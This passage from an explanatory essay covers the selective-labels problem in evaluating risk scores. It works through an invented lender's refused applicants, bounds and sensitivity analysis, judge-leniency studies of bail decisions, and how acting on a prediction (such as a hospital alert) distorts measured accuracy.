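the lender approves if a(x) + u > 0

outcome = b(x) + v

Here a(x) and b(x) depend on recorded features, while u and v are unmeasured influences. If the officers' private impressions are any good, a high u (a reason to approve) tends to go with a low v (a smaller risk of default). Approved applicants are then safer than their files suggest. When u and v follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to have a variance of 1, the average outcome among approved applicants is

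b(x) + c × φ(a(x)) / Φ(a(x))

where c is the covariance between u and v, φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left, which here equals the chance of approval. The fraction is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of approval and 1.2 for someone with a 30% chance. The correction is thus about six times as large for the lender's low-income borrowers. This makes sense, because an officer who approves someone from a group that is usually refused has probably noticed something unusually good about them. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, analysts use a version called the bivariate probit model.

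The analyst must estimate c without seeing any refused applicant's outcome. In principle, this can be done from how outcomes among approved applicants vary with their chance of approval. But a slightly different shape for b(x) could produce the same pattern, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed normal curve. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, describe the model as only weakly identified without further constraints. The estimate is more credible if some recorded fact, such as which officer happened to receive the file, changes the chance of approval without affecting repayment.

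A *shadow variable* has the opposite properties. It predicts repayment, but has no further connection with approval once the analyst accounts for the true outcome and the other recorded features. An analyst can use such a variable to learn how approval depends on the outcome itself. But a lender wants to approve people who will repay, so it has reason to use any recorded fact that predicts repayment. Bücker argues that a characteristic the lender uses in this way cannot be a valid shadow variable. He reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Even a valid shadow variable helps little if it predicts repayment only weakly, because the data are then consistent with an extremely wide range of answers.

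Credit-scoring specialists have developed their own techniques of reject inference. *Augmentation* is a kind of reweighting that groups applicants by score. *Hard cut-off augmentation* labels refused applicants as defaulters if their predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and as non-defaulters otherwise. In our example, a threshold of 10% would label all 350 refused low-income applicants as defaulters, while a threshold of 20% would label none of them that way. *Parcelling* also groups refused applicants by score, but lets the analyst assume that they are riskier than approved applicants with similar scores. Doubling each band's default rate gives the correct answer of 100 defaults among the refused, and tripling it gives 150, but the analyst can't tell from the records which multiplier is right.

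Reject inference has had modest results. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) found no significant difference in ranking performance between augmentation, parcelling and a model fitted only to accepted applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that earlier studies gave little evidence of improvement, and *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) advises using reject inference with care. One likely reason is that the refused files contain no outcomes. If outcomes are missing at random, a well-specified model can already learn the link between features and default from approved applicants. If they aren't, the link may differ for refused applicants, and estimating that difference requires information from a source other than their files.

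### Knowledge from outside the records

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose inferring missing outcomes from the decision-makers' judgments. Their method first trains a model to predict the human decision, since every case has one. If the model gives a case only a small chance, such as less than 5%, of a decision that would reveal the outcome, the method assumes that the experts are right and records their prediction as the outcome. It can then reweight the remaining cases, where decisions vary enough to provide some overlap.

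The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If a call worker decides to investigate, the records show whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. Adding the call workers' predictions made no difference to the model's overall ranking performance, probably because they confidently dismissed only a few calls. The method helped much more in a second test, in which the researchers altered the data so that dismissed calls never led to a removal. That test shows that a model can learn from experts who are right, but not whether the call workers are. If they all share a prejudice, the model will learn it as if it were correct.

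Expert consistency also suits some decisions better than others. When a call worker dismisses a report, "no removal" is a reasonable guess at the outcome because the worker judged the danger to be small. But a lender may refuse an applicant with a 28% risk of default because such loans lose money on average. Even if every officer would refuse that applicant, repayment is the most likely outcome.

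Balachandar and colleagues build two other kinds of knowledge, which they call domain constraints, into a model similar to Heckman's. The *prevalence constraint* uses a published figure for how common a disease is in the whole population. The *expertise constraint* assumes that certain features, such as height, can affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease.

They applied it to 54,746 women in the UK Biobank, a large health database, concentrating on younger women, who don't usually have breast cancer screening. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%. The tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of that, so the rate among the untested must be about 1%, a third of the rate among the tested.

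Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimated risk of breast cancer rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. With the constraint, the trend became more plausible. The researchers could also check some predictions for untested women who returned for a later visit. Cancer was 2.5 times as common in the fifth of these women with the highest predicted risk as in the fifth with the lowest (4.1% against 1.6%). This is good evidence by the standards of the field, although women who return may differ from those who don't.

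If a lender knew that 13% of its applicants would default on a loan, it could subtract the 30 observed defaults from 130 and conclude that 100 of the refused applicants would have defaulted. But it has no obvious source for the 13% figure. Public health researchers can estimate how many people have a disease whether or not a particular doctor tests them. A comparable default rate isn't available for people who never received the loan, and a national rate may not fit this lender's applicants.

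### Reporting a range

Instead of choosing one assumption, an auditor can report every answer that a weaker assumption allows. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general method. They write the default risk of all applicants with features x as

m(x) + (1 − p(x)) × δ(x)

Here m(x) is the risk among approved applicants, 1 − p(x) is the chance of refusal, and δ(x) is the difference in risk between refused and approved applicants with the same features. Missing at random means that δ(x) is zero. With no assumption, δ(x) can take any value that keeps the refused applicants' risk between 0% and 100%. The auditor can also choose an assumption between these two, for example that refused applicants are at most twice as risky as approved ones with the same features. Varying an assumption and reporting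 how the answer changes is called sensitivity analysis.

The ranges for our lender are as follows:

| Assumed risk of refused applicants | Defaults among the 400 refused | Default rate, all applicants | Share of decisions that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything possible | 0 to 400 | 3% to 43% | 57% to 97% |
| One to six times the rate among approved applicants | 20 to 120 | 5% to 15% | 59% to 69% |
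| Same as approved applicants in the same income band | 50 | 8% | 62% |

The lender looks better if the refused applicants are riskier, because more of its refusals were correct. The true share of right decisions, 67%, lies within the first two ranges, but the single figure in the last row is wrong. The multiplier also depends on which applicants are compared. The refused applicants are five times as risky as the approved ones overall (25% against 5%), but only twice as risky within each income band. Recorded features such as income explain part of the difference, so an auditor who accounts for them can defend a smaller multiplier.

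Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third were funded, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They built a credit score from the funded applications and calculated its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The error is 0.143 if outcomes are missing at random. It is between 0.138 and 0.182 if unfunded applicants are between one and two times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. The AUC is 0.637 under the first assumption, and between 0.575 and 0.705 under the second if the upper limit is 1.5 times instead of two.

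The researchers also compared applications from below and above the median income. Assuming that outcomes are missing at random, the squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income group and 0.136 for the higher-income group. The two ranges of possible error begin to overlap only when the multiplier can reach 1.69, so the score can be equally accurate for both groups only if there is a difference in risk of at least that size. Under the missing-at-random assumption, the AUC was almost the same for both groups (0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher).

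The choice of assumption would also affect who gets a loan. Rambachan and colleagues compared a standard score with one based on the highest risk that a multiplier of two allows. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching scores would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

The reported errors are surprisingly large. If 2% of borrowers defaulted, a score that predicted zero risk for every borrower would have a squared error of only about 0.02, so the reported errors may not be on the same scale as the headline default rate. The researchers also assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones. But some unfunded applicants had turned the bank down, perhaps for a better offer elsewhere, and could well be safer.

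### Are the ranges too wide to use?

An audit that shows only that between 57% and 97% of a lender's decisions were right may be of little use to a regulator. The range is 40 percentage points wide because the lender refused 40% of applications, and collecting more applications won't narrow it. A narrower range requires choosing a multiplier, and the choice can look arbitrary. Heckman complained in 2000 that work on bounds and sensitivity analysis would have more influence if it relied on explicit economic models, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026).

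Yet the single figure of 62% also relies on a multiplier, which is set to exactly one within each income band. This assumption is easy to miss because the number never appears. The usual margin of error around 62% covers chance variation among the borrowers but not doubt about the refused applicants, so with enough applications it would become tiny and exclude the true value of 67%. A wide range at least accurately reflects what the records can establish.

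*Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) suggests using recorded features as a benchmark for unrecorded ones, so the multiplier doesn't have to be a pure guess. In a simple version for our lender, imputation predicts 20 defaults among the refused applicants if it ignores income and 50, or 2.5 times as many, if it takes income into account. If the auditor judges that whatever else the officers noticed matters no more than income, the multiplier within each band lies between 1 and 2.5, and between 62% and 69.5% of the decisions were right. Someone who thinks that officers learn a great deal from conversation can reject this limit, but the disagreement is then about whether what the officers noticed matters more than income.

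An auditor can also start from a claim and work out what would have to be true for it to hold. Suppose the lender says that at least 80% of its decisions were right. That would require 230 defaults among the refused applicants, making them 4.6 times as risky as approved applicants in the same income band. The auditor can then ask the lender what its officers could have seen to justify such a difference in risk. For many purposes this is more useful than a best estimate. The figure of 1.69 in the Australian study works in the same way.

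A range can also show which missing outcomes are most worth finding. If the multiplier within each band lies between one and two, the number of defaults among the refused could be from 50 to 100. Nearly all of that uncertainty, 49 of the 50 defaults, comes from the low-income band, so investigating refused high-income applicants would barely narrow the range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) develops this idea for measures of a model's largest errors. It limits the odds of an outcome instead of its probability, which avoids impossible values (eight times a 14% risk would be 112%). In experiments that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when the most informative cases were chosen, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random. This works only if the outcome exists somewhere, as when a discharged patient has received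 care at another hospital, so it can't be done for refused borrowers, who have no repayment record.

Even very wide ranges can sometimes settle a comparison between two decision rules, since the same missing outcomes affect both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows how to test whether an alternative improves on the current rule without making assumptions about how selection works. The test assumes that the current rule's decision was correct in every case where the outcome is missing, which favours that rule as much as possible. If the alternative still makes fewer mistakes for both groups under study, without widening the gap between their approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

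For example, suppose a rule would approve all 100 applicants of one type. Human officers approved 80 of them, and 60 of those 80 defaulted. Even if the other 20 would all have repaid, the rule is right about 40 people and wrong about 60, so refusing this type of applicant would be more accurate. The result applies to yes-or-no outcomes when both kinds of mistake count equally. It also requires some observed good and bad outcomes for every type of applicant, so it doesn't cover people whom a fixed cut-off always excludes.

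The test can't detect our lender's main fault. Under the assumption most favourable to the lender, all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 97% of its decisions were right. Approving any of those applicants would then add mistakes, and so would refusing either income band, because most borrowers in both bands repay. So no alternative based on income is certain to beat the current policy, even though approving everybody would in fact have raised the share of right decisions from 67% to 87%.

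## What do differences between decision-makers reveal?

The lender may already have some evidence about the applicants it refused, because its loan officers don't all apply the same standard. Suppose two officers handled 500 applications each, and every file went to whichever officer was free. The lenient officer approved 400 applicants, of whom 26 defaulted, and the strict officer approved 200, of whom 4 defaulted. Because the files were divided by chance, both officers should have received a similar mix of applicants. The lenient officer therefore approved many applicants similar to those the strict officer refused, and the lender knows whether these borrowers repaid.

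An auditor who sees only the lender's totals can say that between 3% and 43% of all applicants would have defaulted. Of the lenient officer's 500 applicants, 26 are known to have defaulted and 100 have unknown outcomes, so between 26 and 126 of them would have defaulted, or 5.2% to 25.2%. If those 500 are typical, the same range applies to all applicants. It is half as wide as the first range and requires no assumption about what the officers noticed in conversation. If an officer had approved 95% of applicants, the range would be five percentage points wide.

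The share of cases that a decision-maker approves or releases is their *leniency*. Comparing loan officers by leniency works only if files are assigned to them almost at random. The officers must also affect repayment only by approving or refusing, which wouldn't be true if a lenient officer also phoned borrowers to remind them about instalments. Economists call a factor that meets these conditions an instrumental variable, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyses the selective-labels problem in those terms. A leniency design learns from cases that experts would decide differently, which is almost the reverse of how De-Arteaga and colleagues approached child maltreatment calls, where they filled in outcomes for cases on which experts agreed.

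### Contraction, step by step

*Contraction*, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, doesn't require estimating any missing outcome. In a bail court, it works like this:

1. Take all the defendants released by the most lenient judge. Their outcomes are on record.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still free matches the release rate of a stricter judge.
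4. Count the failures among those who remain, and compare them with the stricter judge's failures.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 110 of them fail to return to court. Of those 900, the algorithm would detain the 200 it ranks as riskiest, who account for 60 of the failures. That leaves 700 people released and 50 failures. A strict judge with a similar caseload also releases 700 of 1,000, but has 63 failures. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm's selection produces 13 fewer failures, or about a fifth fewer.

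The procedure needs no guesswork because it only jails more people. Jailing a defendant who went free deletes an outcome that the court already has. Starting instead from the strict judge's 700 and letting the algorithm release 200 more would require outcomes that nobody observed.

Both sides have to release the same number of people because any judge can reduce failures by releasing fewer people, just as the lender can lower its default rate by refusing more applicants.

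Contraction can make the algorithm look better than it is if the lenient judge mostly sits on days when the court hears minor offences, because those cases are easier. The lenient judge must also be much more lenient than the strict one. If the most lenient judge released only 720 people, the algorithm would choose only 20 of the 300 detentions, and the comparison would mostly be between two judges. Contraction also can't be used to estimate what would happen if the algorithm released 950 people, because no judge released that many.

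Mathioudakis, in *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, calls contraction's need for judges at the right level of leniency a major drawback, and proposes a formula that works at any release rate. But the formula uses imputation, which relies on the missing-at-random assumption that contraction was designed to avoid.

The 50 failures also result from a joint policy, in which the lenient judge chose 100 of the detentions and the algorithm chose 200. If that judge is unusually good at identifying risky defendants in the courtroom, part of the result is due to the judge, and the algorithm might do worse alone. The samples are also small. With 1,000 cases per judge, chance would produce a gap of 13 failures or more about one time in five even if the two policies were equally good, so researchers usually pool cases from many judges.

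### Judges in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained an algorithm on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

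The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These releases seem like mistakes, but a judge could recognise the risk and still think jail so harmful that only an even higher risk would justify it.

Comparing strict and lenient judges helps to separate these explanations. If judges rank defendants correctly and differ only in how much risk they tolerate, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, where cases appeared to be assigned effectively at random. These 577 groups averaged 909 cases and about 13 judges each. The researchers sorted the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. Compared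 with that group, the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and the strictest fifth 22.3 points fewer.

The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% came from that group. The rest were lower-risk people, whom these judges jailed while releasing others with a much higher predicted risk. The same pattern appeared in the stricter groups.

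Contraction compares stricter judges with an algorithm that chooses additional people to detain from among those the most lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth, with a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 points, or a 20.1% reduction by raising it 6.6 points. Averaged over all four stricter groups, it would have needed only 48.2% as many additional detentions for the same reduction, or achieved a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

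These gains could be misleading if the lenient judges were especially good at reading defendants. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges were better at reading defendants, those with similar files should have behaved worse when other judges released them, but the predictions were about right for every group.

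### Which New York results depend on imputed outcomes?

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. If it released the same share of defendants as the judges did, it would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could keep missed court dates constant and cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a 42% reduction.

This algorithm would release some people whom the judges jailed, and contraction can't provide their outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed those outcomes, which would make the simulated algorithm look better than it is if the judges had acted on information missing from the data, such as gang tattoos.

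The researchers therefore tried a worst case, in which everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates was still 58.3% as large as in the main simulation, and the reduction in jailing was 44.2% as large. That is about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail. The gains survive partly because most of the improvement at a constant release rate comes from jailing risky people whom judges released, and those people's outcomes are known.

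The findings therefore need quite different assumptions:

| Finding | What it needs besides recorded outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| 56.3% of the riskiest defendants whom judges released missed court | Nothing |
| Only a third of the second fifth's additional detentions came from the riskiest 12% | Near-random assignment |
| The same benefit from 48.2% as many additional detentions | Near-random assignment, and lenient judges who are no better at reading defendants |
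| 24.7% fewer missed dates, or 42% fewer people in jail | Outcomes missing at random |
| About 14% fewer missed dates, or 19% fewer people in jail | Near-random assignment, with the worst case for everyone the lenient judges detained |

The evidence that judges misrank defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain from replacing them. But there is some reason to think the imputation was roughly accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a rule that predicted what judges would usually do with a given file, and it outperformed the judges. This suggests that the judges' departures from their usual practice were mostly noise. If so, New York's judges were unlike our invented loan officers, whose private impressions were accurate enough to make imputation miss half of the defaults among refused applicants.

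Another objection is that judges might care about more than missed court dates. The researchers found that an algorithm trained only on missed dates would also have reduced rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the same release rate, so a special concern with violence doesn't explain the judges' choices. They also warn against applying this argument to sentencing, where judges properly consider remorse, retribution and other things that the outcome data don't measure.

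### Do judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it?

The New York simulations assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. In practice, judges often overrule it, and they may have information that the algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A risk-scoring tool recommended release or detention, and judges overruled it in 18% of all cases and in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention.

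For each judge, the researchers measured the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, outcomes they called misconduct. They compared it with the share the tool would have produced at the same release rate. Because the release rates match, a judge who overrules the tool merely because they prefer to release more people will get the same result as the tool. Only a judge who ranks defendants differently will do better or worse.

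Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the tool would match that rate by releasing the lowest-scoring 80%. Evaluating the tool then means estimating how much misconduct there would be if everyone in that group went free.

No judge releases the whole group, but some come close. Suppose judges who release 85% of it see a misconduct rate of 14%, and judges who release 95% see 15%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 15.5% for the tool. If the defendants released by the judge being compared with the tool have a misconduct rate of 18%, that judge has done 2.5 points worse than the tool. The researchers repeated this calculation at different score cut-offs to cover every judge's release rate.

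One study found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithmic tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. For nearly 70% of judges, overrides were no better than random.

The study's findings relied heavily on near-random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. In another check, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and used bounds for the remaining defendants, and the results were similar to the main ones.

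Extending the line still requires a guess about its shape, which is safer over a short distance. The judges in this city released 83% of defendants overall. At our lender, the strict officer approves 40% of applicants, and 2% of those approved default. The lenient officer approves 80%, and 6.5% of those default. A straight line through those points reaches 8.75% at full approval, but the true figure is 13%. The line falls short because risk rises steeply among the last applicants. Of the 100 people the lenient officer refused, 39 would have defaulted.

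The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on file, so an auditor couldn't tell the two groups apart by counting overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting cash bail, and the worse judges to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

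Angelova and colleagues caution that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to measure each one's performance reliably, so a court could not confidently use them to let only the best tenth of judges overrule the tool. They could still estimate what share of judges beat the tool because they corrected for chance variation across the whole group. The study is therefore much better evidence about how discretion works across the court than about whether a particular judge should keep it.

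### Removing discrimination from a risk score

Lenient judges can also help auditors compare groups. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as a difference in risk scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Measuring this difference requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

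They begin by imagining a "supremely lenient" judge who receives cases at random and releases nearly everyone. That judge's records would show what almost any defendant does when free. New York City has no such judge, but some of its judges release 85% or more of defendants, so they extrapolate the trend across judges to a 100% release rate, much as Angelova and colleagues did. This estimates a few averages, such as the overall misconduct rate and how strongly misconduct correlates with race or a past conviction. These averages are enough to measure and remove the discrimination, though they don't reveal what any particular jailed person would have done.

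For a score that adds up weighted inputs, the gap between equally risky Black and white defendants is

Δ = the sum of Γₖ × βₖ over all inputs k

Here βₖ is the weight on an input, and Γₖ is the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose that among defendants who would behave identically, 40% of Black people and 30% of white people have a previous felony conviction, perhaps because the police watched Black neighbourhoods more closely. If a conviction adds 8 percentage points to the score, this input contributes 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 percentage points to the gap. The remedy is to subtract 0.10 from this input for every Black defendant, adjust each other input by its own difference, and refit the score.

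A conventional score trained on released defendants rated Black defendants 2.5 points (8%) riskier than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted score removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error. The accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which reduced the error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the discrimination. Removing the discrimination then made the score very slightly less accurate, although Arnold and colleagues call the combined result a rare "free lunch".

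The adjustment for discrimination also worked fairly well without judge comparisons. When the researchers calculated it from released defendants alone, the remaining discrimination was small and statistically insignificant. In this dataset, the lenient judges mattered much more for accuracy than for fairness. The adjustment uses race explicitly, which the researchers acknowledge might itself be illegal under American anti-discrimination law.

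### When the harsher judge is simply the better one

Many leniency studies also assume *monotonicity*. In its strict form, this means that a more lenient official would approve everyone a less lenient one would. Officials then rank cases in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for approval.

If monotonicity held in our lender's case, we could find the default rate among the applicants on whom the two officers would disagree by subtraction. The lenient officer approved 200 more people than the strict officer and had 22 more defaults, so the rate would be 11%. But if the strict officer were a poor judge of risk and had 30 defaults instead of 4, the same subtraction would give minus 4 defaults among 200 people. That is impossible, so we would at least know something was wrong. If the strict officer had 15 defaults, the result would be 5.5%, which is just as meaningless but looks reasonable.

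The consequences can be worse when researchers use differences between judges to find out what a decision does to people. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, gives an example with three judges who each decide whether 1,000 defendants are liable for negligence. In each caseload, 600 people were negligent and 400 were careful. The judges differ only in how often they make mistakes:

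| Judge | Error rate | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Total found liable | People negligent in future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 570 | 20 | 590 | 522 |
| 2 | 30% | 420 | 120 | 540 | 532 |
| 3 | 45% | 330 | 180 | 510 | 538 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a finding of liability never improves anyone's behaviour and sometimes makes it worse. Negligent people have an 80% chance of being negligent again, whatever the judge decides. Careful people have a 10% chance of becoming negligent, which rises to 20% if a judge wrongly finds them liable.

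A researcher who sees only the last two columns would conclude the opposite. Judge 1 finds 80 more people liable than judge 3, and 16 fewer of judge 1's defendants are negligent later. Dividing −16 by 80 gives −0.2, and every other pair of judges gives the same ratio. This wrongly suggests that a finding of liability lowers the chance of future negligence by 20 percentage points.

The error arises because judge 1 is more accurate but looks harsh. Compared with judge 3, judge 1 finds 240 more negligent people liable, which has no effect on them, and finds 160 fewer careful people liable, which prevents 16 of them from becoming negligent. The estimate can keep the wrong sign even when few defendants are careful, although it then moves towards zero. If 90% of defendants were negligent, it would be about −1 percentage point.

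Researchers often rely on a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, which allows exceptions as long as each person's chance of a harsh decision tends to rise with the harshness of the judge. Mungan's example violates this too, because careful people are least likely to be found liable by the judge who finds the most people liable. Mungan proves that the condition must fail when judges differ in accuracy, the evidence is equally informative in both directions, and no judge leans strongly towards one answer before seeing it. A strong presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, makes the condition more plausible if judges hold it to very different degrees, because differences between their decisions may then reflect strictness more than skill. The data usually can't show whether the condition holds, since each defendant appears before only one judge.

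The three bail studies do not rely on monotonicity. Angelova and colleagues could not plausibly assume it, because it would require their judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct, and they found large differences. Even without that assumption, differences in skill can bias the estimates. If the most lenient judges are also the most skilled, the defendants they release will have unusually low misconduct rates, and a line extended through those rates will make full release look safer than it is.

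### What happens when one rule decides every case?

All these methods work only if similar cases receive different decisions. If an organisation replaces its officials with a single automated rule, it no longer has lenient officials whose records show what happened to people like those the rule rejects.

For our lender, the two officers' disagreement reduced the range for the overall default rate to 20 points. If software approved the same 60% of applicants in total, the range would go back to 40 points. The lender's decisions might well be better, but its auditor would have less evidence that they were better.

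The same would happen in a court that stopped judges from overriding an algorithm because most of them do it badly. If the city that Angelova and colleagues studied had let its tool decide every case, nobody could have compared the judges' overrides with the tool's recommendations, or noticed that a tenth of the judges were improving on it. Records from before the change would remain useful for a while, but would become less relevant as the kinds of people arrested changed and as the city revised its tool, which it had already done several times.

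Some variation might still occur by accident. Arnold and colleagues suggest that changes in policy or prices could replace differences between judges if their timing is as good as random. For example, a lender that lowers its minimum credit score from 650 to 620 will learn how people between those scores repay. It will still learn nothing about anyone below 620. If the economy weakens in the same month, it also won't know whether missed payments are due to the new borrowers or the recession. To get better evidence, a lender will have to vary some of its decisions on purpose.

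## What if the decision changes the outcome it is judged by?

Suppose 100 of the invented lender's 600 borrowers pay a higher interest rate because a model gives each of them a 15% chance of default. Fifteen of them default, which makes the model look perfectly accurate, but only 10 would have defaulted at the standard rate. The other five couldn't keep up with the higher instalments.

The lender has a repayment record for each of these borrowers, so this isn't a problem of selective labels. Each borrower has two informative potential outcomes, one at each interest rate, but the records include only the outcome at the higher rate. Even if an auditor recovered the outcomes of all 400 refused applicants, they still wouldn't learn that the higher rate caused a third of these defaults.

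*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes outcome performativity as a special case of a wider phenomenon, in which using a model changes the data it later encounters. Another case is when customers rearrange their finances to get a better credit score. The term "performativity" comes from the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence such as "I apologize", which performs an action instead of describing one. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and spend more on helping them, so if the help works, many of the predictions will turn out to be wrong.

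*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a prediction self-fulfilling if the response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, as with the lender's higher rate, and self-negating if the response makes it less likely. Self-negating predictions are also called self-defeating.

### A useful alert that looks inaccurate

Suppose a hospital alert flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients would have a serious complication, compared with 5% of the other 800. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which halves their risk, so 40 of them have a complication instead of 80.

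| | If nobody acted on the alert | After doctors act on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complications among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 |
| Complications among the other 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who have a complication | 40% | 20% |
| Share of all complications that the alert flagged | 67% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged patients who have no complication | 95% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.66 |

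The third, fourth and fifth rows show the alert's positive predictive value (PPV), sensitivity and negative predictive value (NPV). The alert flags the same patients in both columns, but three of the four measures of accuracy get worse. If the treatment prevented every complication in the flagged group, the PPV and sensitivity would both be zero and the AUC would be 0.40, worse than guessing. A hospital that withdrew the alert because of its poor accuracy would have 40 more complications.

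*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A model may therefore look less accurate when the treatment it prompts is more successful.

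The bias can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's true accuracy stayed the same but its alerts led doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured PPV by about 65%.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the model has deteriorated. The hospital's records would look the same if flagged patients had only a 20% risk to begin with and the treatment did nothing. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to know the treatment's effect.

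Ansari and colleagues' correction makes this explicit. It first works out how much the model changed the overall rate of complications:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share treated) after deployment − (effect of treatment × share treated) before deployment

Here the effect of treatment is its average effect on the patients who received it. The corrected PPV is then

observed PPV − (effect of the model / share of patients flagged)

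In the example, nobody received the treatment before the alert was introduced. Afterwards 20% of patients did, and it lowered their risk by 20 percentage points, so the model's effect was −0.04. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20, or 40%, which is the true value. An auditor who believed that the treatment lowered risk by only 10 points would get 30%.

Ansari and colleagues found that their corrected figures were close to the true ones in simulations. A real hospital would have to estimate the treatment's effect from a trial, or from records that contain every important reason doctors treat some patients and not others. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. If doctors dropped a precaution because there was no alert, complications among unflagged patients would rise and the NPV would change too.

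A simpler check is to count how often doctors act on the alert, which Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording. Suppose doctors had treated only 20 of the 200 flagged patients. At a 40% risk, about eight of those 20 would have had complications without treatment, so treating them could not have cut the total from 80 to 40. Something else must have changed, perhaps the model or the patients.

### A harmful model whose ranking improves

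van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the opposite case. A cancer centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients who benefited most.

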